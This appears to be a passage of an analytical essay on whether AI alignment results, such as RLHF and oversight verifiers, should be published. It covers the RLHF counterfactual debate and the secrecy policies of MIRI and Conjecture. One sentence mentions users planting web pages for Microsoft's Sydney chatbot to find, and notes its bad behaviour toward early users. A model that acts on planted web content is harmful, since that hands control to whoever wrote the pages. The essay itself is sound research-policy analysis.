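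He wrote that each RLHF project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure, and he did not conclude that all such work is good.

The two figures in the second premise are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they describe one person's contribution, not the effect of RLHF as a technique, and they don't separate the effect of publishing RLHF from the effect of developing it.

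The first and third premises seem to conflict, because if others were about to develop RLHF, the team's work brought little safety benefit either. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's post appeared, raised this in the comments. He recalled defenders of RLHF telling him years earlier that nobody else was likely to do the work. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do it, and that the benefit came from doing it early. His team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, so safety researchers could start on the next problem sooner, while companies would have adopted the method whenever it became profitable.

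If that is right, the early work gave safety researchers a head start of several years and barely changed when companies adopted the method. But Christiano concedes that researchers mostly couldn't use the head start. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up methods did not work well even on GPT-3. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that suit smaller models, which Christiano calls the most compelling argument against the work's impact. It is also doubtful that the work left the date of commercial adoption unchanged, since members of his own team brought the method into OpenAI's products.

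The fourth premise matters less in this case than it might in others. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and Christiano expected that if ChatGPT had not shown the public what language models could do, GPT-4's release would have. OpenAI released it in March 2023, so without ChatGPT the public would have underestimated AI for only a few more months. The premise also assumes that the early investment would otherwise have come later. If ChatGPT drew in companies that would have stayed out, its effect on investment would not fade this way.

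### The $10 billion reply

Habryka objected mainly to the second premise. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. That success had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He judged the effect equivalent to on the order of $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities research.

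He also denied that other groups were about to do the same thing. He wrote that GPT-3 had been available for a year and a half before ChatGPT (the gap was actually nearer two and a half years), and that the only other lab focused on capabilities to have built its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

Christiano disputed nearly every step. GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than GPT-3 even before its chat training. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, whereas OpenAI had offered earlier models mainly to developers. Most people had not noticed how good language models had become, but they were going to find out soon anyway. He thought training on good example dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

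He also objected that the claim was too large. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and several other products had all influenced investment in AI, and if each received credit on Habryka's scale, the credits would add up to far more than the total investment. This objection is weaker than it looks. Another commenter gave the example of two founders who would each have failed without the other. Each is responsible for the company's whole value, so their separate effects add up to twice that value. Christiano himself later pointed out that a hundred independent influences, each typically worth $10 billion in either direction, typically change the total by only $100 billion, because many of them cancel out.

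The two came closer to agreement once they defined their terms. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large technology companies. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT accounted for half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. His $10 billion was then 8–20% of the variation he attributed to products. Christiano had been using a narrower definition of investment, and said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5% in the broader total.

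They still disagreed about how much the money would speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring it forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI spending does, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as effective, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race.

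Neither side had data for these figures, and a third commenter thought the total was also too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would need about 55,000 new staff at $300,000 a year, but they employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. The commenter guessed that the major companies invested about $50 billion together. An extra $10 billion would be a fifth of that, which makes Habryka's estimate either less plausible or, if correct, much more alarming.

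The exchange concerns the effects of developing RLHF and releasing ChatGPT, not of publishing the research. OpenAI built ChatGPT with a method its own staff had helped invent. Keeping every RLHF paper private would not have prevented most of the harm Habryka describes, because OpenAI could still have released the product, and investors and rivals would still have noticed. His $10 billion figure is therefore mainly a reason not to develop such a method inside a company that will sell it.

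Publication mattered more once rivals wanted to respond. A company that decided in December 2022 to build a competitor to ChatGPT could read how OpenAI had trained its earlier instruction-following models. Beyond the lost weeks, Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, an effect that an estimate of how many days RLHF saved leaves out. Christiano agreed that this effect was probably more important. He went further in an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that most of the harm ultimately comes from many people being able to develop AI.

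### What other chatbots can show

The disagreement about RLHF's importance is partly empirical. Commenters looked for a model that differed from ChatGPT only in its training, and found two candidates.

One was an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. OpenAI used reinforcement learning against a reward model to train its successor, text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had run small Turing tests on the older model with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

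The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed the newer model's underlying training data or made other improvements at the same time. More importantly, both models learned from human ratings, so comparing them doesn't show what a company would have had with no human feedback. One commenter argued that repeatedly training a model on its own best-rated outputs is itself a kind of reinforcement learning, which would make this a comparison between two forms of RLHF.

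The other candidate was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly with early users in February 2023 that Habryka called it economically unviable. He took it as evidence that the next best method was no substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But he relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and the training data may have been at fault. A commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find.

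Sydney does illustrate, however, that two training methods can produce similar answers to ordinary questions and very different answers to hostile users. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, so a method that improves the average answer only modestly could still determine whether the company has a product to sell.

Schulman's 2024 account falls between the two positions. Asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models, he said that one round of training on human-written examples would probably not have been enough. He said several rounds, with people editing the model's outputs each time, could have come "pretty close", but would have taken real work and looked "a bit more like RL". This supports Christiano's view that a substitute existed, but also suggests that the substitute would have used much of the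 same idea as training on human feedback.

### Four different questions

"Others would have done it anyway" can mean that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, or that they would have done so as soon, as well, or in public. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the evidence for the others is weaker.

Christiano's best example of others who would have developed RLHF was Schulman's team. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought the team would "pretty obviously" have built RLHF or something equally good. Schulman later confirmed that he and his team had changed direction after GPT-3.

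Habryka was unimpressed, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. A later biography from Stanford's HAI research institute does list scalable oversight among Schulman's interests. In any case, Schulman worked at the same company as Christiano and knew his results, so the example shows that OpenAI could have replaced Christiano, but not that the industry could have replaced OpenAI's research.

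An independent case is hard to find. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, so Habryka was wrong that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving co-wrote the Sparrow paper. The people who knew the method best spread it by changing jobs as well as by publishing.

It is even less clear how soon an independent group would have arrived at the method. Google already had two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but according to Schulman they mostly played characters for fun and could not help with practical work such as rewriting code. When Meta released its Llama 2 models in July 2023, its researchers recalled that reinforcement learning had seemed unstable and rather obscure to people in their field, but reported that it had proved highly effective. They had the published papers and the example of ChatGPT to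 change their minds. Without either, a sceptical team might have taken years to try it. Dated internal research proposals at Google and Meta would help settle this, especially any written before the researchers had read OpenAI's papers.

The only question researchers could still test directly is whether a substitute would have worked as well as RLHF. They could take a single base model, train one copy with RLHF and others with the best methods that don't use a reward model, and give each team the same budget. Ordinary and hostile users could then compare the results without knowing which was which. The quality of the substitute also matters for safety. Christiano thought the likely alternatives were "hackier" and might give developers no clear way to change what they were rewarding. An industry built on such methods might have progressed more slowly, but oversight researchers would also have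 had less to build on.

Publication is the part people most often take for granted. OpenAI published its early RLHF work when the method had little commercial value, but its technical report for GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the training method. A company that first developed RLHF in 2022 to fix a product would have had much less reason to explain it to rivals. Academics might then have used chatbots for years without knowing how developers had trained them, and would have found it harder to study why chatbots flatter or mislead users. So RLHF might not have been openly published even if it was certain to be invented. A high chance of rediscovery therefore doesn't guarantee a high *r* in the earlier formula, because *r* includes only rediscoveries that others publish.

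### What the years since have added

Some of Christiano's premises look better now than they did in January 2023, and some look worse.

The claim that RLHF mattered little to profits has proved a poor general guide, although it covered only that moment and came with an expectation that the method would become more important. In the 2024 interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, put the then-current GPT-4 about 100 points above the original on the Elo scale, which rates models by how often people prefer their answers. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. Schulman replied that most of the gain came from training after pretraining. That later training includes better data and repeated rounds of deployment as well as RLHF, so RLHF accounts for only part of the gain. Still, a safety researcher who assumed in 2020 that feedback methods would stay commercially unimportant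 would have been wrong within three years.

The first premise has held up better. CriticGPT and the prover-verifier games, both from 2024, trained models against learned judges, as RLHF does, to make human checking easier. They came seven years after the first RLHF paper, which is consistent with Christiano's admission that the models of 2020 were too weak. These results show that oversight research needed RLHF, but not that it needed it as early as 2017.

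Later systems also rely less on human feedback. Christiano had suggested in the discussion that models might eventually predict human judgements so well that developers would hardly need to collect new ones. By the end of its training in 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 needed no new human labels. A company starting late might therefore have skipped some of the expensive data collection that had made the approach look impractical before 2017. This strengthens the case that someone would eventually have developed the approach anyway. But DeepSeek could draw on eight years of published work on learned rewards, so its success can't show how a company would have managed without that work.

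### Applying the case to a new result

This history suggests that a group arguing to publish a new verifier should name the people it expects to find the same result, and check whether they have worked with the group or read its drafts. If the only candidates are former colleagues, as they largely were with RLHF, the group has little evidence that others would find the result independently. The group should also compare the verifier with the best existing substitute on the same model, including on inputs designed to fool them, because rivals without the verifier will use that substitute.

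The group also needs to ask who will sell products based on the result if it stays private. If an academic team with no product withholds the paper, the method may stay out of commercial use for a while. Withholding mainly delays competitors when a company will train its next model with the verifier, and the product may still set off a race. If the group wants to publish early because safety researchers need a head start, it should be able to name something those researchers could do with the verifier on today's models.

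The history of RLHF doesn't show how long the result would take to appear elsewhere, which is what the group most wants to know. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2022 without OpenAI's papers, and ChatGPT combined a new training method with a stronger model, a free service and a public that had not been paying attention. The delay may also be shorter today because AI systems do a growing share of the research. RLHF is also not a typical case. People argue about it because it became so profitable, while oversight papers from the same years that no company used have attracted no such debate. A group that judged every new result by RLHF would probably overestimate the commercial effect of most of them. To estimate how often publication speeds up the industry, researchers would need to follow a set of oversight results from the time they appeared, including the ones that nobody adopted.

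## Policies that keep results private by default

An organisation can adopt a general rule of non-disclosure by default instead of deciding about each result separately. Results then stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced such a rule in November 2018, and the company Conjecture published a more detailed one in July 2022. Both rules cover more than scalable oversight, and some of the reasons given for them apply to scalable oversight much better than others.

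### MIRI's rule

MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on aligning very capable AI since about 2003. In 2017 it started a research programme to replace the usual foundations of machine learning. Developers normally train a model by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. The trained model may work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI's researchers wanted methods that people could understand and direct from the start. They wrote software to test their ideas, but they mainly hoped for "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense.

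Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the rule in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which several colleagues helped to write. Most results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually because staff expected a specific safety benefit. Soares gave five short reasons:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
2. Half-formed ideas would not be much use to outsiders.
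3. Researchers would reach important insights faster if they didn't have to explain and justify their ideas to a wide audience.
4. Insights about alignment might lead to insights about capabilities, and researchers could think more freely without that worry.
5. Researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers later, before anyone released it.

Soares illustrated the point about half-formed ideas by comparing MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed these into a few equations, and most scientists lost little by waiting for them.

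The worry about capabilities rested on a contrast between two kinds of insight. One is like interval arithmetic, a way to bound the rounding errors that can build up in a computer's calculations. A program carries a lower and an upper bound through each calculation, so if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This takes extra work and doesn't make any other calculation faster. Its only benefit is a guarantee about the size of the error. Soares wrote that if alignment research produced insights like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible once they were easy to explain.

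The other kind is like probability theory. Researchers relied on probability and statistics to invent machine learning and still use them to understand their algorithms, even though probability theory alone can't sort pictures of cats and an engineer can build a program that sorts them without thinking much about the theory. An insight of this kind might help capabilities researchers years later, in ways nobody foresaw. Since MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find, Soares called for caution and possibly very long delays.

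Soares added that this danger matters less if very powerful AI is close, because a basic insight would then have little time to influence how developers build it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if the shorter estimate was right.

### Thinking more freely in private

MIRI's least familiar argument is psychological. Soares reported that many of its researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas whose possible effects on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. If researchers look only for publishable ideas, they rule out every idea that is only *probably* safe, and the important ones may be among those. MIRI therefore tried "closed" retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long approval process. Researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there.

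The evidence consists of reports from people who knew what the arrangement was meant to achieve. The retreats may also have helped. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI observed that small research retreats seem to produce an unusual number of productive conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and limited length. Many of its staff also found during the pandemic that they worked better when they lived with other researchers in quiet rural areas. To find out what secrecy contributes, MIRI would have had to compare closed retreats with equally small and short ones whose participants were free to publish.

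### The costs MIRI expected

Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because fewer people could try working with it. Outside researchers would miss insights that could speed up their work, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to judge whether MIRI's work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also create social awkwardness and administrative work.

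Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, was not very worried about what outsiders would lose, and expected to bear the rest in full. It had not adopted the rule earlier because it had depended more on outreach and donations. Soares still predicted that, on the whole, secrecy would make the research significantly faster.

Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, objected that keeping results private by default was very bad for building a field of alignment research. MIRI had already said that it no longer aimed to build the field. It thought most people worried about advanced AI were already doing some form of outreach, and that it would contribute more by working directly on the central problems.

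### Which reasons fit scalable oversight

Of the arguments for keeping results private by default, the claim that outsiders have little use for early results applies least well to scalable oversight. Soares's example was logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Few machine learning researchers had any reason to use it. Oversight results are usually more practical. Kim and Lee, for example, reused the prover-verifier idea. A group that withholds a tested verifier therefore deprives outsiders of more than MIRI did by withholding its notes.

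MIRI's worry about capabilities also applies differently to scalable oversight. The danger MIRI feared might appear five or ten years after an insight, but a verifier that scores answers can serve as a training signal immediately. Its inventors can measure the gain before they decide whether to publish. They don't need a long delay to find out where the work might lead, though what they measure may give them a reason to want one. The danger also doesn't shrink if powerful AI is close, though Soares thought it would for MIRI's research, because the verifier already works on the systems that companies are building.

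Both of his analogies can apply to a single paper. The readability training in the prover-verifier experiment resembled interval arithmetic, since it made solutions easier to check but reduced the model's accuracy. The verifier resembled probability theory, though it helped with capabilities more directly. A rule that covers all of an organisation's findings, or even all those from one project, would keep both the readability training and the verifier private.

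The argument about thinking freely may apply to oversight researchers too, especially if they avoid asking whether a critic could serve as a training reward. But MIRI didn't train leading models, so keeping an idea inside MIRI kept it from the people most likely to misuse it. At a company that trains leading models, those people are the researchers' own colleagues. Members of the team that did OpenAI's early RLHF work also brought it into the company's products, and a rule against publishing would not have stopped them. To get the protection that MIRI had, an AI company would also need to limit who inside the company can use a result and for what.

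Any group could share ideas internally first and judge their dangers later, without keeping most results private. Even a group that publishes nearly everything can review each paper before release, as long as researchers can decide against publishing without harming their careers.

Researchers save time by not writing papers, but they lose time when they repeat work or miss a mistake that an outsider would have noticed, so urgency alone doesn't justify either publishing or withholding results.

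MIRI made an exception for the work closest to scalable oversight. Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Paul Christiano during an internship at OpenAI, joined MIRI and continued to study how to make iterated amplification safe. He announced that his research would remain public by default because he thought the task needed an entire field working together. MIRI agreed that the exception was reasonable, and Hubinger said he would still review each result for possible harm. According to MIRI, he published two new proposals for debate and a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI in 2020. These papers were theoretical, so the exception doesn't show whether MIRI would have released a working recipe for training a verifier.

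### How the private research turned out

In December 2019 MIRI said that it was making steady progress but that the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The project had also moved too slowly, given how soon he thought powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the programme. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the work back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

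In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI repeated Soares's verdict and added that it now thought it very unlikely that anyone's alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It prioritised policy and communication over research, and said it would expand its research team partly to explain its results better. MIRI did not blame secrecy for the failure in either update, although "poor execution" could include it.

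The project's failure is only weak evidence that secrecy harmed it, because ambitious research usually fails under any policy. Suppose that a project like this has a 10% chance of success if its researchers publish, and that secrecy either has no effect or cuts the chance to 5%. The chance of failure under secrecy is then 90% if secrecy is harmless and 95% if it isn't. Someone who considered these possibilities equally likely should, after seeing the project fail, raise the probability that secrecy does harm from 50% to only about 51%.

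The failure is even weaker evidence about whether the rule prevented harm. The rule was meant to keep insights away from people who would use them to advance capabilities, and a project that produces few insights hardly tests it. Only people who have read the private notes can tell whether they contained anything dangerous or were as harmless as most outsiders would have guessed.

Soares predicted that secrecy would speed up the work but later judged the work too slow, which counts slightly against his prediction. But nobody knows how fast it would have gone in public. MIRI's open research from the same period is a poor comparison, because MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. In 2020 it singled out two open projects as its most interesting: a new framework for thinking about agents, and a theory of reasoning when the truth may lie outside every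 hypothesis under consideration. Researchers had chosen to publish these projects, perhaps because they were safer or further along.

By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and it decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million. So a few large donors were willing to support work that the public couldn't see, at least for a time. A less established group might not find such donors.

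Most of the private work stayed private even after it failed. Soares and others still had some hope for the underlying theory, so they could believe the details were dangerous. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and another team could repeat the attempt without knowing what went wrong.

### Conjecture's rule

Conjecture, a company that hoped to fund alignment research partly through commercial products, trained and studied large language models. It expected some of its staff to discover ways to make AI more capable. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out who could know about such discoveries and how a result could become public.

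Conjecture gave three reasons for publishing the policy itself: outsiders could hold the company to a public commitment, other organisations could share secrets with it more confidently if they followed similar rules, and critics could suggest improvements. It later said that many organisations had supported the policy in conversation but none had publicly committed to anything similar.

Conjecture's main argument for dividing up information was that "trust does not scale". If each of *n* people independently keeps every secret with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do so is *p*^*n*. Conjecture calculated this chance for 30 people. The columns for smaller groups show what it hoped to gain by telling fewer people.

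| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 5 do | All 10 do | All 30 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

For a 90% chance that all 30 people keep quiet, each would have to be about 99.65% reliable, and few managers could tell that from 99%.

Dividing people into teams protects each secret better, but it may not make leaks rarer overall. If six teams of five each hold a different secret, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping it, then each secret has a 77% chance of staying inside the company, compared with 21% if all 30 people knew it. But the company still has 30 people who might talk, so the chance that nothing leaks is still 21%. That chance improves only if people find one secret easier to keep than six, as Conjecture believed they would.

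The calculation also treats all leaks alike, whether a remark to a friend who doesn't understand it or code sent to a rival. As with the unilateralist's curse, the figures assume that each person's chance of talking is independent of everyone else's. Shared habits would make the chance that nobody talks higher than the table shows. These objections make the exact percentages unreliable, but the argument for small groups still holds.

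Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy has drawbacks. It wrote that researchers do better work when they can ask many people questions, and that nearly all ideas are valuable only because others can build on them. It also expected secrets to become harder to keep as they grew older and more numerous, so it preferred to classify whole projects and collections of code, even though this meant hiding some harmless material.

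### Who may know, and who decides

Staff marked every project as secret, private or public.

| Level | Who may know | How it can become more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on an access list | Every project member and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of listed groups, such as another safety organisation | Every project member must agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
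| Public | Anyone | Already open, and Conjecture assumed that it could not take the information back |

Leahy was the "infohazard coordinator", with a fixed line of successors, and had access to every secret and private project. At the start of a project, Leahy and the project's leader discussed what information it covered, what people had already written about it, who knew and who needed to know. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. A technical project that might conceivably improve capabilities was supposed to start as secret.

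Before adding someone to a secret project, a member had to consult the leader and give the others a chance to object. Leahy settled disputes and could veto a choice even if the whole team supported it. Staff were to discuss secret and private work aloud when possible, because written messages leave traces.

Employees signed non-disclosure agreements, and anyone, including senior managers, who leaked on purpose would lose their job. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide, possibly with outside help. The company promised leniency for honest mistakes so that people would report them quickly. It also planned to review the rules and access lists every quarter.

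Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, in the version published on a forum, included examples for staff. In one, an employee at an informal gathering hears a stranger describe an excellent idea related to a secret project, and may never meet the stranger again. The advice is to listen but say nothing about the project. Conjecture described the slow approval process as "a feature and not a bug". It also acknowledged that secrecy is lonely, particularly at a young company where most employees socialise with one another and talk mainly about work. Stress could cause leaks, so managers considered giving people some open projects or letting a trusted friend know the broad outline of a secret.

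### What the rule leaves to judgement

One reader complained that Conjecture had described a process without explaining how to decide whether an idea is hazardous. The company did give five examples of hazardous disclosures. Three were leaks of code, techniques or theories that would let others train AI systems faster. The other two were revealing that Conjecture was using, or was interested in using, a published technique for that purpose.

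Conjecture's example about techniques would probably cover a verifier that improves training, although it mentions only faster training. But the policy doesn't specify how much safety benefit would justify releasing the verifier. Under MIRI's rule, a specific safety benefit is a usual reason for release, but the rule leaves open who must agree that the benefit exists.

The examples about published techniques make sense if a rival could learn which ideas work from Conjecture's interest in them, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But a company that followed them for scalable oversight could not say that it trains its models with debate or AI-written critiques. Outsiders would then know less about how the company supervises those models, even though the methods are public.

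The release procedure also drew criticism. One commenter thought that unanimous decisions would slow the company down and that outside advisers would take months to reply, and suggested giving one person the decision and asking outsiders to vote within a month. Another noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each new member must consent. As a result, the secrets that the company is most likely to leak by accident are also the hardest for it to release on purpose.

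Conjecture gave outsiders a say only when it wanted to publish, so a mistaken decision to keep something secret could last indefinitely. At first it said it was considering four advisers: Christiano, Hubinger, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the version on Conjecture's website, names no advisers. It also omits an earlier promise to write better guidelines for classifying projects after a few months' trial.

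In 2023 two anonymous critics objected to how much depended on Leahy, the only person who could see all of the company's work. They said other employees might not know enough to tell whether the company was making AI more dangerous, though they were unsure how serious this problem was in practice. A commenter on the original policy had said that Leahy would also find it hard to plan well if nobody else knew all the facts, and had recommended that at least two people know every secret.

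The critics also pointed out that Conjecture's leaders could change the policy at any time. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, which released large language models openly, before adopting one of the strictest policies in the field. A commenter replied that it was unfair to hold a change towards caution against someone. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the critics' point, because a leader who can introduce a policy after changing his mind could also drop it if he changed his mind again.

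Conjecture's non-disclosure agreements restrained employees, but no outside body could require the company to follow its own policy. Conjecture relied mainly on reputation, arguing that in such a small field nobody would trust a known leaker again. Reputation works less well against a company that hides too much. Conjecture said its rules covered only risks from advancing capabilities, not merely embarrassing information, but an outsider could not check this without seeing the secrets.

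Conjecture's dispute with its critics shows how keeping results private affects debate. The critics complained that Conjecture had revealed too little about its new research plan for anyone to judge it. Conjecture replied that they had failed to engage with its current direction. The critics proposed that Conjecture show the details to a few trusted researchers, which would have allowed some outside judgement without publication.

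The policy drew some praise as well as criticism. In a comment on *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective on the company's first eight months, Pace called the policy thoughtful but disagreed with parts of it.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. Its policy set no expiry date for secrets and required every project member to agree before one was released. That agreement may be almost impossible to get once a company's staff have left. A group that copies the policy should decide in advance who can release its results if it closes.

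### Leake's case for extending secrecy to the whole field

MIRI and Conjecture made rules for their own staff, but in 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake argued that nearly everyone should share ideas and results about AI only in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers.

Leake argued that building some kind of superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, and that far more people, with far more money, are attempting the easier task. A published idea therefore mostly reaches people who will use it for capabilities. Even a design meant for alignment is dangerous if they use it, because a few changes or mistakes could turn it into an unaligned system. Leake thought this applied especially to work that makes AI understandable or helpful, since "a helpful AI will help anyone". Much of scalable oversight is work of this kind.

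Leake also suspected that people who take alignment seriously tend to reason better than others, and so need other people's ideas less. If so, publication helps capabilities researchers more than alignment researchers. A result that speeds up both fields can still do harm, because alignment has to succeed before capabilities do. Leake rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, because drawing attention to it spreads it further. Leake also rejected the excuse that an effect is small, since many small effects add up.

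Leake admitted there was no good system for sharing research privately, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. Leake thought this would slow alignment research but not make it impossible. In later discussion, Leake acknowledged that research on what goals to give an AI tends to be safe to publish, and said the purpose was partly to make people think before publishing anything.

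Several replies disputed that useful secrets are so easy to find. Leo Gao, an AI researcher who was sympathetic to caution, wrote that it is hard to think of anything that greatly improves capabilities, and harder still to persuade others that it works. Researchers ignore most new ideas because there are too many to test. The valuable information is which ideas are correct, and generally only strong experiments or the word of a respected researcher will convince people of that.

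Gao's argument is a good defence of publishing speculation, but it is weaker for tested oversight results, because a paper on a new verifier typically includes the experiments that Gao said readers would need. Another commenter, who agreed with Gao, said that someone who had both found a cheap way to improve training and confirmed it with experiments should reconsider publishing.

In a different reply, a commenter estimated that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up progress there by less than 10%. Ending publication, however, might halve the speed of safety research. Suppose that dangerous systems are 12 years away and that safety research needs 10 years. If secrecy removes a full 10% speedup from capabilities, those systems arrive after 13.2 years, but safety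 research now takes 20.

The size comparison rests on a weak assumption, that each safety researcher adds no more to capabilities than anyone else. Another participant cited RLHF as a counterexample. The first commenter doubted that RLHF had made so much difference, but accepted that the conclusion would change if safety research was unusually good at producing such advances. This seems most likely for scalable oversight, so the comparison is more convincing for safety research as a whole than for this part of it.

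Oliver Habryka, Christiano's main opponent in the argument over RLHF, gave a sympathetic reading of Leake's position. On his reading, a method that makes AI follow instructions better in the short term also helps developers sell the AI, and the profits attract more investment in dangerous systems. Buyers don't pay for the added risk of extinction, so the market doesn't correct the problem. As with RLHF, this argument depends less on whether rivals read the research than on whether someone uses it to build a product.

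Others asked for examples of alignment work that had accidentally advanced capabilities. One supporter of Leake's view declined to give any, because naming a dangerous paper would draw attention to it. The refusal is consistent with that view, but it leaves sceptics with no evidence to examine. A critic suggested telling a trusted third party, who could confirm that the examples existed without revealing them.

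The replies also disagreed with MIRI about how secrecy affects thinking. One critic wrote that the field's best people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy", whereas MIRI's researchers had said that privacy helped them think. Both could be right, because MIRI's staff could discuss anything with their colleagues, while a lone researcher who followed Leake's advice might have nobody to talk to. Newcomers would be worst off, since they usually earn trust by publishing.

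Conjecture's arithmetic also applies to a private network for the whole field. If each person is 99% likely to keep a secret, one shared with 200 people has only about a 13% chance of staying among them. Commenters suggested encrypted posts and a forum that records who reads what, but a reader could still take a screenshot. One critic concluded that any group large enough to compete with the AI companies would be too large to keep its secrets, and that smaller, isolated groups would lack the lively exchange needed to solve the problem.

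Leake's advice makes most sense for a tested training method that nobody else is close to finding, and least sense for a warning that some form of oversight fails, since developers may need that warning to avoid an accident. If Gao is right that evidence matters more than ideas, a cautious group might publish the warning, describe the method in general terms and hold back the experiments that show how well it works.

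## Delayed, partial and restricted release

A group that doesn't want to publish a result in full or withhold it entirely can release part of it, show it only to chosen outsiders, or publish it after a delay. The protection depends on how much of the missing part readers can work out for themselves, how the chosen outsiders use the result, or how soon someone else finds it during the delay.

### Four levels of disclosure

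*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 paper by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, arranges these options in a "disclosure ladder".

| Level | What the group releases |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, the tests it used, overall results and a summary of known uncertainties |
| Public with redactions | The same material without the prompts, model weights or attack details that would help capabilities, plus a recorded reason for the cuts |
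| Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who repeat or attack the study under agreed terms |
| Delayed release | The result's existence and the reason for waiting now, and the material itself once the risks have fallen or defences exist |

A group can set different levels of access for different parts of one result, so that outsiders can see the evidence for a safety claim without also getting the capability. Navaie compares this to the way drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug.

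The comparison is imperfect. A drug company can announce that its drug works because patents usually stop rivals from selling it. AI developers protect many of their training methods only through secrecy, so good evidence that a method works is already useful to a rival.

MIRI and Conjecture required a decision before anyone could release a result. Navaie's procedure instead makes openness the default, and a group needs approval to restrict anything.

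The approval comes from a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert on the subject. A company may substitute its own safety team for the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. But if the company claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, the committee must include a named external reviewer. If the company uses that claim to justify deploying a system, it needs a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review the ethics of medical research.

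The committee completes and signs a five-part form, and a missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then shows the disclosure level, the kinds of material the group is withholding, the date or condition for reconsidering, and who signed.

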